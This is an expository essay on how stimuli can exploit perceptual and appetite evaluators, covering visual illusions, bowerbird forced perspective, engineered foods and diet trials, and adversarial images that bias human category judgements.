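A viewer who follows the rule underestimates the speed of the low-contrast pattern in this test but makes smaller errors overall than one who trusts the measurement. The rule is also right on average for low-contrast patterns that give a measurement of 10. Their average real speed is 8, because slow patterns that measured too fast outnumber fast ones that measured too slow. The experimenter produces an illusion by choosing a pattern whose real speed is 10.

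The rule does worst on fast, low-contrast patterns. When such a pattern moves at 20, the average perceived speed is 16, and the mean squared error is 32, compared with 25 for the measurement alone. Anyone trying to exploit this evaluator would therefore use a fast, low-contrast pattern.

The expectation of slow motion can change with experience. When experimenters repeatedly showed people patterns that mostly moved fast, their perception of faint, slow patterns gradually shifted as if they had come to expect higher speeds. A rival explanation is that the illusions come from a link between speed and contrast in natural images rather than from a general expectation of slow motion.

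### The dispute over culture

If people learn their expectations from their surroundings, those who grow up in different places might see different illusions. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported such differences for the Müller-Lyer figure. They showed 12 versions of it to nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world and counted how often each person's answer fit the illusion. The groups they classed as European were the most susceptible. The San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion.

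Segall and colleagues suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to interpret angles as corners, as in Gregory's account. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, psychologists then found similar patterns with other illusions involving straight lines and perspective. The Müller-Lyer result became a leading example in the argument that psychology relies too heavily on Western participants.

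Amir and Firestone reject the claim that culture creates the illusion, partly because of problems in the original data. Most of the non-Western groups lived in rectangular houses, including the Bété of Ivory Coast, who were among the least susceptible. The Zulu participants, who lived mostly in round houses, were slightly more susceptible than average. Segall and colleagues also excluded people whose answers looked confused or biased, which removed more than half of some groups. The Zulu would have scored closer to the Western groups if everyone had been included. Many of the researchers who gave the test relied on interpreters, and one admitted feeling an impulse to correct unexpected answers.

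Earlier fieldwork also conflicts with the theory. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga, forest peoples in India, experienced the illusion more strongly than English participants did. (The difference from the English was not statistically significant in Amir and Firestone's reanalysis.)

Experiments on animals and on people born blind are stronger evidence. Santacà and Agrillo trained guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When they showed the fish two equal lines with fins, the guppies generally chose the one that looks longer to people. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys also seem to see the illusion, although a test on pet dogs in Britain found no sign of it.

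Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from birth or soon after because of dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and the children wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Shortly after the patch came off, every child chose the line with outward fins as the longer one in every version of the figure, though the test did not measure how much longer it looked. Critics object to the small sample, the crude measure and uncertainty about what the children had seen in infancy. Amir and Firestone reply that, even with one trial each, all nine children would choose that line by chance only once in 512 times.

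Other researchers have tested the illusion by touch. When people trace raised versions of the lines with a finger, those blind from birth experience the illusion about as strongly as sighted people. In an older case, however, a patient of Gregory's who lost his sight in infancy and regained it about fifty years later was largely unaffected by such figures.

Together, the experiments make it very unlikely that anyone needs to grow up among buildings to see the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they don't show how much experience changes its strength or affects other illusions. More recent comparisons of city dwellers in Britain and the United States with villagers in Namibia have found large differences in how the two groups see other figures, including the café wall illusion, in which staggered rows of tiles make parallel lines look tilted.

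The Müller-Lyer figure, which one person discovered by drawing on paper, has misled most people tested since, as well as several other species. Someone looking for a way to mislead viewers can therefore use such a figure without knowing anything about the individual viewer.

### What a ruler can do

Knowing about an illusion doesn't remove it. People who have just measured the Müller-Lyer lines and found them equal still see one as longer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision works largely independently of what a person believes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the illusion to argue that people can learn to recognise the pattern and distrust their impression of it.

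A person therefore has at least two evaluators here, perception and considered judgement. The figure keeps fooling perception, but fools judgement only until the person has a reason to check. Checking is usually easy. A ruler is enough for the lines, and the two grey squares look the same when the rest of the checkerboard is removed.

A change of viewpoint can often expose illusions built at full size, too. In *Male bowerbirds use forced perspective architecture to get more sex*, Yong (2012) gives the example of the castle at Disneyland, which uses a technique called forced perspective: its upper bricks are smaller than its lower ones, so it looks taller from the ground. A visitor who climbed the tower could see the real size of the bricks, so a builder using forced perspective needs to know where the viewer will stand.

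### The bowerbird's court

The male great bowerbird of Australia controls where females stand to watch his display. He builds an avenue of sticks, up to a metre long, that opens onto a court covered with grey and white stones, shells and bones. The female watches from inside the avenue while he waves coloured objects across the entrance.

In *Great bowerbirds create theaters with forced perspective when seen by their audience*, Endler, Endler and Doerr (2010) found that males put smaller objects near the avenue and larger ones farther away. An object's apparent size is roughly proportional to its width divided by its distance. A 2 cm stone 50 cm from the female's eye and a 4 cm bone a metre away both cover about 2.3 degrees of her view. If they swapped places, the bone would cover 4.6 degrees and the stone 1.1. The male's arrangement therefore makes the court look more even. If bowerbirds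 see perspective as people do, it also makes the court look smaller, which might make the male or the objects he waves seem larger.

When the researchers reversed the gradient, the males restored it within three days, and after two weeks it differed little from the original. Kelley and Endler report in *Male great bowerbirds create forced perspective illusions with consistently different individual quality* (2012) that when they later improved the gradients instead, each male returned to his own previous level within three days. Differences between males also persisted from one breeding season to the next.

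Male great bowerbirds with more even courts tend to mate more. Kelley and Endler (2012), in *Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds*, found that the court's appearance from the female's position explained much more of the variation in mating success than the steepness of the gradient did. This is a correlation, so males with good courts may also be better in other ways that females notice.

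The male can look for an effective arrangement by trial and error. Endler told Yong that males spend about 80% of their time at the bower moving objects, checking the view from the avenue and moving them again. This lets a male see the display from the female's position before she arrives to evaluate it.

Adult males may need little testing, however. In *How do great bowerbirds construct perspective illusions?*, Kelley and Endler (2017) cleared one court at each of 14 bowers and filmed the repairs. The males began after about 45 minutes on average. At the ten bowers with usable footage, the first ten objects they placed already formed a gradient about as good as the old one. The males seem to have known roughly where each size belonged, perhaps from trial and error when they were young.

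The materials also limit what a male can build. In another experiment, males given objects from a different bower made gradients that resembled the donor's rather than their own. But a shortage of good objects cannot explain why males undid the researchers' improvements, because the objects were already in place. A male trying to make the illusion as strong as possible would have left them there. He may instead be following a habit or an inherited rule that works well enough.

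Females may not experience an illusion. The vision researcher Barton Anderson argued that the mating data don't show what matters to the female or why. She may prefer an even texture, or the evenness may make the male easier to see. The court also affects what she hears. Endler, Meehan and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic effects complement visual displays of Great Bowerbird bowers*, played sounds at bowers and found that the stones, bones and shells strengthened some frequencies at the female's position and weakened others.

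No one has shown that the female loses by choosing the male with the best court. If only a capable male can arrange stones well, she is choosing a good mate and W is high, so the court would not be an exploit even if it made her misjudge sizes.

### Searching for illusions by computer

A computer program can search for illusions using a model that predicts what people see. It can generate pictures, use the model to predict how people would see each one, and keep those where the prediction differs most from what the picture actually shows. Such models can also make the same errors as people. Amir and Firestone cite work by Zeman and colleagues in which a computer model of part of the visual system responded to the Müller-Lyer figure much as people do.

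The formula for perceived speed shows why any illusion found this way has to be tested on people. The predicted error grows with both speed and noise, so a program that maximizes it would choose the fastest and faintest pattern available. It would soon propose patterns too faint for anyone to see, and people shown them would report no motion. The search would have found a flaw in the model rather than in human vision. Elsayed and colleagues used artificial networks to compute small image changes that alter what people report seeing, and they also had to show the results to human participants.

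### Errors that cost little

Most illusions do not harm the viewer, so it is reasonable to call them errors rather than exploits. Misjudging a drawing did not cause our ancestors to have fewer children, so there was no selection against the error. The fact that harmless illusions persist is therefore weak evidence that harmful ones would too.

The errors are also limited in size. In the Bayesian model, the perceived speed always lies between the measurement and the most common speed, so a searcher can bias the viewer's estimate but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. The Müller-Lyer figure changes perceived length by a little over a quarter, whereas a male wasp can mistake a flower for a mate.

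But people and animals use the same guesses when more is at stake. *The Challenge of Illusory Perception of Animals*, a review, suggests that markings that change an animal's apparent size or brightness could affect how mates and rivals judge it, and that motion illusions could help predators and prey avoid being noticed. Field evidence for such effects is scarce. If they occur, a bias of a few per cent could decide a contest between nearly equal rivals, because the one that looks slightly larger might win without a fight.

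## Foods engineered for appetite

Food companies look for recipes that people will buy, and they can test each one on people much like their customers. Here V is a person's drive to eat a food, and W is the benefit of eating it. Unlike a cuckoo's egg, which has no value to the host, a biscuit does contain the energy that its taste signals. Extra energy was usually worth having when food was scarce, but another 500 calories are worthless or harmful to someone who already eats enough. A food is therefore an exploit only to the extent that it makes people eat more than is good for them.

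At least two evaluators affect how much a person eats. One responds to how good the food tastes, and the other signals when to stop. Companies have openly searched for foods that score high on taste, but the best diet trials suggest that much of the overeating comes from stopping too late.

### Searching for the bliss point

Howard Moskowitz, a consultant with a Harvard doctorate in experimental psychology, spent more than three decades improving soups, pizzas, salad dressings and pickles for companies such as Campbell Soup and Kraft. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes how food engineers vary many features of a product and companies pay ordinary consumers to spend hours sipping, smelling and tasting the versions. The tasters rate each one and say how likely they are to buy it.

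When Moskowitz developed a new flavour for the soft drink Dr Pepper, he tested 61 versions of the sweet flavouring in 3,904 tastings, according to Publishers Weekly's *10 Food Secrets You Need to Know*. That is an average of 64 tastings per version. He then used regression, which fits a curve to the ratings, to find the best formula. People like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a point, and then like it less. Moskowitz called the peak the *bliss point*. The simplest curve with a peak is

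> liking = a + b × s − c × s²

where s is the amount of sugar. The peak is at s = b ÷ 2c, which may be a level that nobody has tasted yet.

The method saves even more work when several ingredients vary. Four ingredients at five levels each allow 625 recipes, but a curve of this kind, with a term for how each pair interacts, has only 15 unknown numbers, and a few dozen recipes are enough to estimate them. The interaction terms let the best level of sugar depend on, say, the amount of vanilla. An experimenter who assumed that the effects add up, as they roughly did for gulls' eggs, would miss this dependence.

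Tasters differ in which recipe they like best. In Retro Report's *Bliss Point*, Moskowitz says that varying the ingredients revealed groups of bliss points, which led the pasta sauce brand Prego to sell three or four versions and eventually 37. Selling several versions helps because if, for example, half of tasters like a drink best with 8% sugar and half with 12%, no single version can be everyone's favorite.

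| Sugar | Rating by the first half | Rating by the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 8% | 70 | 54 | 62 |
| 10% | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 12% | 54 | 70 | 62 |
| 14% | 34 | 66 | 50 |

A company that sells one drink should choose 10%, which is nobody's favourite. If it sells two, everyone can have a drink they rate at 70.

Sweetness is only one of the features that matter. Moskowitz's 135-page report on the Dr Pepper tests also covered aroma, the strength of the vanilla and *mouth feel*, which includes sensations such as dryness and gumminess. Moss writes that mouth feel predicts craving better than anything except the bliss point. People's liking for fat may not peak the way it does for sugar. *The battle over "food addiction"* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's preference kept rising as the fat content increased, and adding sugar raised it further.

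A food company needs a product that is safe, cheap and able to last weeks on a shelf. Industrial ingredients meet these requirements easily, so the requirements limit the company's search for appetizing foods less than the resources needed to grow a tall stem limit an orchid.

Selection continues after the panels have finished, because companies keep the products that people buy again. This can favour features that no panel rated. For example, a snack that people finish quickly might sell more packets, even if nobody at the company thought about eating speed.

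### Four weeks on a hospital ward

Nutrition researchers often sort foods with a system called NOVA, whose fourth group, *ultra-processed food*, consists of industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives. Surveys had linked these foods to obesity, but people who eat a lot of them may differ in other ways. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first randomised trial. Twenty adults lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered about twice as much food as each person needed, matched the diets for total calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked.

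People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, an increase of about a fifth. They gained 0.9 kg during two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg during two weeks on the unprocessed one.

The participants reported similar hunger and fullness on the two diets and rated them as about equally pleasant. The trial therefore offers little support for the idea that people overate because the food tasted irresistible, although with only 20 people it could have missed a small difference in pleasantness.

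The diets differed in other ways that could explain the result.

| Food offered | Ultra-processed | Unprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| Calories per gram in meals, with drinks | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Calories per gram in meals, without drinks | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Share of calories from protein, with snacks | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Weekly cost of ingredients for 2,000 calories a day | $106 | $151 |

The ultra-processed meals contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved a fibre supplement in the drinks. The two diets had similar calories per gram when the drinks were counted, but drinks do little to fill people up. The solid food on the ultra-processed diet had about 85% more calories per gram than the solid food on the other diet. People also ate it faster, taking in 17 more calories a minute.

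The lower share of protein may have contributed. People ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, as if they kept eating until they had enough. To get 350 calories of protein, someone has to eat about 2,240 calories of food that is 15.6% protein, but 2,500 calories if it is 14% protein. Hall and colleagues calculated that this effect could explain at most about half of the extra eating.

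One result from the trial suggests that processing alone does not make people overeat. Each participant spent one day a week in a chamber that measured energy use, and ate from a separate menu that day. On those days people ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 calories and 2,627, so some ultra-processed menus evidently do not cause overeating.

Later trials have not shown which feature matters. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) notes that the American trial compared very different dishes, such as ravioli and baked cod. It also describes a Japanese trial in which people ate 813.5 more calories a day on ultra-processed food. That trial had only nine participants, all men, and the diets differed greatly in fibre.

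### Eating speed

*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested how eating speed affects energy intake by comparing two diets in the Netherlands, both about 95% ultra-processed. One diet had foods with textures that make people eat slowly, and the other had foods with textures that make them eat quickly. The researchers matched the diets for energy per gram and portion size, and the 41 participants liked both equally, at about 70 out of 100. Each diet lasted two weeks.

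The participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet without feeling hungrier, and the difference in intake did not shrink over the two weeks. The slow diet also contained less fat, but the difference was still about 310 calories after correction for the fat served. Eating speed could therefore explain much of the gap that Hall and colleagues found, particularly in combination with energy density.

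Speed matters because fullness takes time to develop. The energy in a meal is

> grams per minute × calories per gram × minutes

The two Dutch diets differed in eating speed by 43% but in intake by only 14%, so people partly corrected for speed. If they had always stopped after a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, any increase in speed or energy density would have raised their intake in proportion.

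Another randomised trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (2026), lasted 11 days and likewise found that people did not later make up for eating less on the slow diet. A food can exploit appetite this way without being unusually pleasurable. If it is soft and energy-rich, it can deliver its calories before the signal to stop eating arrives, and a cook could make such a food at home.

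Processing may also raise the insulin response to a meal. *Scientists Gave People 2 Nearly Identical Meals. One Triggered Much More Insulin* (Dockrill, 2026) reports a trial in which 32 people ate two 300-calorie meals on separate days. The ultra-processed meal included deli turkey, instant mashed potato and a cookie, and the other included a boiled egg, a banana and cheese. The meals matched to within 1% for carbohydrate, fat, protein, water and salt, yet insulin rose much higher after the ultra-processed meal and stayed higher for about two hours. The researchers suspect that changes to the food's physical structure, or additives, caused the difference. They measured metabolism over three hours, so the result doesn't show that the ultra-processed meal would make anyone eat more. People also burned more fat after the ultra-processed meal, which doesn't fit a simple account of why such food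 is fattening.

### When ultra-processed food follows the guidelines

An ultra-processed diet can also lead to weight loss. In the UPDATE trial, 55 overweight or obese adults in England had all their meals delivered to their homes (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*). Each person was assigned eight weeks of minimally processed food and eight of ultra-processed food, in random order with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the UK's official healthy-eating guide, and people could eat as much as they wanted.

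Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Before the trial, they got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so they lost weight on the ultra-processed diet without giving up such food. The kind of ultra-processed food they ate evidently mattered.

Processing still made a difference. The researchers estimated from changes in body composition that the gap between the diets was about 170 calories a day, a third of the gap in the American trial. The ultra-processed foods again contained more energy per gram. Taste may also have contributed this time, because people rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower. Ten people dropped out while on that diet, and nobody did while on the ultra-processed one. But participants' control over their cravings improved more on the minimally processed diet,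 which would be surprising if they had simply found the food dull.

The category "ultra-processed" is too loose to identify an exploit. It includes sweets, but also mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals. In the Dutch trial, two trained coders disagreed about the NOVA group of 2% to 9% of the foods, depending on the meal. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (2026) covers nine trials and concludes that pooling their results would be of little value because the trials vary so much in quality and method.

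### Defining and pricing a strong food

A more precise definition would specify what a food contains. Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019), in *Hyper-Palatable Foods*, collected the foods that other researchers had described as extremely appealing and looked for shared features. They found three combinations, and a food qualifies as *hyper-palatable* if it has any of them. The carbohydrate in the last row excludes sugar and fibre.

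| Combination | Thresholds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | Over 25% of calories from fat, at least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of calories from each | Cake, ice cream |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | Over 40% of calories from carbohydrate, at least 0.20% sodium by weight | Bread, crackers |

The thresholds are easy to apply, but they are based on researchers' descriptions rather than on how much people eat. According to *Are All Ultra-Processed Foods Created Equal?* (2026), they capture 70 of the 75 foods discussed in earlier literature. They also capture 62% of the 7,757 foods in a US government database, including some with reduced-fat labels and vegetables cooked in cream. A definition this broad can't single out unusually strong stimuli. It also excludes drinks such as Dr Pepper. In Britain, *Nutrients or processing?* found that 46.8%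 of food items met the definition, and about four fifths of those were ultra-processed.

There is some direct evidence that combining ingredients raises a food's value. Foods rich in both fat and carbohydrate are rare in nature, apart from breast milk. *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (DiFeliceantonio et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which people bid for snacks while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Some snacks contained mostly fat, some mostly carbohydrate and some both. People offered more for the snacks with both than for either of the other kinds, although they liked all three equally and the snacks contained the same number of calories. Brain regions involved in reward also responded more to the combination. If each calorie of fat and each calorie of carbohydrate had a fixed value, a snack with half of its calories from each would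 have been worth only the average of the other two kinds.

The participants judged energy density less accurately for the snacks they bid more for. Their estimates were better for fatty snacks than for snacks containing carbohydrate, alone or with fat.

*Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight* (Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues, 2021) reports a weaker result from a repetition in the United States. Participants saw pictures of 36 snacks in 120-calorie portions and bid up to $5 for each. A computer then made a random bid on one snack. Participants who had bid more than the computer paid their bid and got the snack, and the others received $5. The 30 participants of healthy weight bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for carbohydrate snacks, but not significantly more than for fat snacks. The 30 who were overweight or obese showed no preference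 for the combination.

If the effect exists only in people of healthy weight, it cannot by itself explain why heavier people continue to overeat. It may help explain how people become overweight, after which their response may change. The study compared different people at one time, so it cannot test whether this happens.

### Whether such foods are addictive

The psychologist Ashley Gearhardt has led the case for calling these foods addictive. She and her colleagues developed the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies to eating the diagnostic criteria for drug addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite harm. About 14% of adults in the general population meet its threshold.

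In 2022, Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio compared highly processed foods with tobacco, using criteria that the US Surgeon General had applied to smoking in 1988. They argued that the foods meet every criterion, because people eat them compulsively and the foods affect mood, reinforce the behaviour and trigger strong cravings. Critics reply that nobody has found an ingredient that works like nicotine, and that everyone has to eat. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio answer that scientists classed tobacco as addictive because of how people behaved, and that a rapid dose of refined carbohydrate and fat could have a similar effect even if no single drug is responsible.

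*Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the popular claim that foods engineered for appetite flood the brain with dopamine, as cocaine does. The researchers injected 50 adults with a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so a release of dopamine should reduce how much tracer binds. They scanned each person after an overnight fast and again starting half an hour after the first sip of a 418-calorie milkshake high in fat and sugar. Average binding was 2.9 both times, so the scans showed no large dopamine release on average.

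Stimulant drugs reduce binding by 10% to 20% in such scans, so the milkshake's effect was probably much smaller. But nicotine reduces it by only about 5%, and some studies have failed to detect any reduction. Two scans of the same person can differ by about 6% without any drug. The result therefore counts against comparing the milkshake to cocaine, but not against comparing it to cigarettes. A smaller pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did find a response. Darcey and colleagues also excluded people with a history of disordered eating or addiction, who might have responded most.

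Moskowitz says the bliss point only makes food delicious, not addictive. He may be right for most people, since most who eat these foods do not meet the scale's criteria for addiction. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether an addiction requires an identifiable drug. The answer has legal and medical consequences, but a food can exploit appetite without being addictive. The participants in the American and Dutch trials overate without reporting any unusual desire for the food.

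### What pushes back

Satiety limits overeating even when it is delayed. In the trial by Hall and colleagues, daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. In the second week, people still ate 459 more calories a day than in the second week of the unprocessed diet, so two weeks was too short to show whether the gap would close. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalysed the meals from that trial and concluded that people are somewhat sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

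Dieting relies on considered judgement to overrule appetite. A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can act on the measurement, but a dieter who knows that biscuits are a bad idea still has to resist them each time they want one, and often eats them anyway. Fewer than 0.1% of UK adults follow all of the official healthy-eating advice, and nearly 70% follow less than half of it, according to Dicken and colleagues. Price, habit and convenience contribute to these figures as well as appetite.

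Knowledge also helps little when people can't tell that they are overeating. Forde and colleagues told participants that their study was about protein, and only 4 of the 41 guessed that it concerned texture or eating speed. Participants felt no fuller when they ate 369 more calories a day.

Labels give shoppers better information, but a company can change a recipe to get a better label. British traffic-light labels show red for products high in fat, saturated fat, sugar or salt. Many of the reformulated products in the UPDATE trial's ultra-processed diet were of a kind that usually carries green and amber lights, yet people lost only half as much weight on that diet as on the minimally processed one.

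Taxes act on the cost term in the searcher's formula. In 2018, Britain introduced a levy on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. Many manufacturers cut the sugar to below that level, often replacing it with calorie-free sweeteners. The tax reduced the sugar in the drinks, but they stayed sweet because the companies still had every reason to appeal to the evolved taste for sweetness.

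GLP-1 drugs change the evaluator itself. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which helps signal fullness to the brain. It breaks down within minutes, but drugs such as semaglutide mimic it and stay active for days. In a study Blundell and colleagues published in 2017, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. When they could eat as much as they wanted, they ate 24% fewer calories on semaglutide than on the placebo. They also had fewer cravings and a weaker preference for fatty, energy-rich foods.

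Semaglutide has a much larger effect on weight than was seen in any of the diet trials. Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021 that people taking it lost an average of 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on a placebo. Both groups also received advice on diet and exercise. The food on sale and the companies' reasons for selling it had not changed. When participants stopped the drug and the advice, they regained about two thirds of the lost weight within a year, so the drug had suppressed the old response without removing it.

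Companies can also adapt to the way these drugs alter appetite. In 2024 Nestlé announced a range of small, high-protein frozen meals for people who take them.

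## Images computed to mislead human viewers

Researchers who want to mislead human viewers have used artificial networks to search for misleading images, and shown people only the finished ones. A food company can test each new recipe on people because it has only a few ingredients to vary, but a small colour photograph consists of about 150,000 brightness values, too many to adjust by asking people what they see. The method depends on the images' effect transferring from networks to people, so it works only where networks and brains make similar mistakes.

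Here V is a viewer's tendency to say that a picture shows some category, such as a dog, and W is whether it actually does. W is easy to determine for an ordinary photograph, but harder once a program has heavily altered it.

### Glimpses of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations against ten networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave the networks an artificial retina, a first stage that blurs the image more towards its edges, as the eye does. This made the perturbations less likely to rely on details that a person could not see.

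The 38 participants sat at a fixed distance from a screen. A picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns, called masks. Participants then pressed a button to say whether they had seen, for example, a cat or a dog. People make mistakes at this speed even on ordinary photographs, so small effects become measurable. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, something these networks cannot do.

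The program could change each brightness value by up to 32 of 255 levels, enough for people to notice. A visible pattern might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so the researchers also tested the same pattern turned upside down. The flipped pattern no longer lined up with the picture and changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the flipped one.

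Another condition gave people two wrong answers to choose from, to test whether a perturbation could steer them towards one in particular. Someone choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the program had altered to make networks report a dog. A pattern that only degraded the picture should not have favoured the targeted answer, but people chose that answer significantly more than half the time. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

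People with unlimited time to look generally recognised the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may correct the mistake if it has time, or that people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that a search on networks without feedback does not find.

### Two brightness levels out of 255

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people without a time limit. They acknowledge that their first experiment is the 2018 one reported again, so the two publications contain only one measurement of brief glimpses. In the later paper, they estimate that the upright pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped one.

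Veerabadran and colleagues also ran the cat-and-dog test on about 50 new people with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one, so some of the difference remained even with extra time. However, the upright pattern may have caused more errors just by hiding parts of the animal that people needed to see.

The main experiments avoided this problem by asking people to compare two altered versions of one photograph. In one experiment with 389 participants, a trial might show two versions of an omelette photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had as long as they wanted to decide which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their choices tended to change with the question, in the direction the networks predicted, whereas someone who just preferred the sharper version would have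 picked the same one for both questions.

The program changed each value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Averaged over these sizes, it shifted people's choices by an estimated 5 to 7 percentage points. With the smallest change, people chose the version altered toward the category in question 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that the program had not used favoured that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is statistically reliable because so many took part, but it is nearly useless for predicting what any one person will choose.

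The type of network used to alter the image also affected people's choices. Convolutional networks process a picture through small local filters, whereas self-attention networks can compare distant parts of it directly. When shown one altered version from each type, people more often chose the self-attention version as the better example of the target category. Perturbations from self-attention networks followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose versions whose perturbations contained stronger edges. The artificial retina, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, made no reliably large difference.

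### How adversarial training helps

Networks become better guides to human mistakes after *adversarial training*, which developers introduced as a defence. For each training photograph, a program finds the perturbation within some budget that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the network to label the altered photograph correctly, and repeats this for many photographs. If w stands for the network's adjustable numbers, training looks for the w that minimizes

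> average over photographs x of [ maximum of error(w, x + δ) over all perturbations δ no larger than ε ]

To see why this should help with transfer to people, suppose a network can tell cats from dogs by the fine texture of their fur or by the shape of their ears.

| Cue | Correct on ordinary photographs | Change needed to reverse the cue | Correct if a program may make changes of up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
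| Fur texture | 95% | 1 | 0% |
| Ear shape | 85% | 12 | 85% |

Ordinary training favours fur texture over ears because texture gives the right answer more often. An attacker can then reverse the network's answer with a texture change of size 1, which a person who looks at the ears will ignore. Adversarial training with changes of up to size 3 makes texture useless as a cue, so the network has to rely on the ears. The attacker must now make a cat's ears look like a dog's, a change that also affects people.

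Evidence from brain scans is consistent with this explanation. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to scans of four people's brains to predict how areas responsive to faces, bodies or places would react to a picture. Ordinary networks predicted the scans well, but tiny perturbations to a picture could change their predictions greatly. Perturbations that worked on one ordinary network often failed on others, whereas those made using adversarially trained networks also worked on other networks. They have not yet tested the perturbations on people.

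*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that networks became harder to fool after being trained to match activity in human visual areas. Matching a later visual area helped more than matching an early one, and brain responses to the same pictures helped more than random signals or responses to other pictures.

### Changing most people's reports

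Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to produce much larger effects on people. They measured a perturbation by its overall length, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with each brightness value running from 0 to 1. With 150,528 values, the largest possible length is about 388, and the typical distance between two photographs is about 130. Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on budgets of up to 30, because people's answers are stable under random changes of that size. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of length 30 changes each value by

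> 30 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 of 255 levels

This is less than the 32 levels that Elsayed and colleagues allowed, but a limit on total length lets the program make much larger changes in a few places.

The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask, then chose from nine animal categories, including dog, bird, fish and crab, with no time limit. When the program used an adversarially trained network to push pictures away from their original category with a perturbation budget of 30, participants no longer named that category in about 90% of their reports. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

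The program could also aim for a particular category, which people then reported about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Fading in a real photograph from the target category did not work within the same limit on how much the image could change. The program could start from almost any image, with success rates of 55% for photographs from the internet and social media and 70% for random noise. People's reports changed little as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

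The most effective network had been trained against perturbations of length 3, or about 2 levels per value if spread evenly. A network trained at length 1 influenced people less. This fits the fur-and-ears example if reversing some of the cues that people ignore takes a change of length between 1 and 3. Training at length 10 brought no further gain. Even perturbations computed with the best network had to be about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in a second network of the same kind.

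### Fooled or correctly describing a new picture

The people in this experiment may not have been fooled. If a program has painted a recognisable bird over a dog, "bird" is a reasonable description of the result. Elsayed and colleagues rejected this possibility for their own images because people with unlimited time still saw the original category. That argument is weaker for the images made by Gaziv and colleagues, because looking for eight times as long made little difference.

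The limited budget doesn't settle the question, because the distance between two pictures is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. On a blank white image of the size that Gaziv and colleagues used, a black line one pixel wide and 250 pixels long uses a budget of

> √(250 × 3) ≈ 27

(The 3 is there because each pixel has three colour values.) A line that long could outline a small cat, and a viewer who recognised the cat would not be fooled. The program also produced recognisable animals from random noise, where there was no original animal to misjudge.

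A viewer who answers "bird" may be right about what the picture looks like, but is wrong if they take it as a record of what stood in front of the camera. A skilled photo editor could mislead them in the same way, so the experiment shows that a program can forge pictures automatically with fairly small changes, not that it has found a hidden flaw in human vision.

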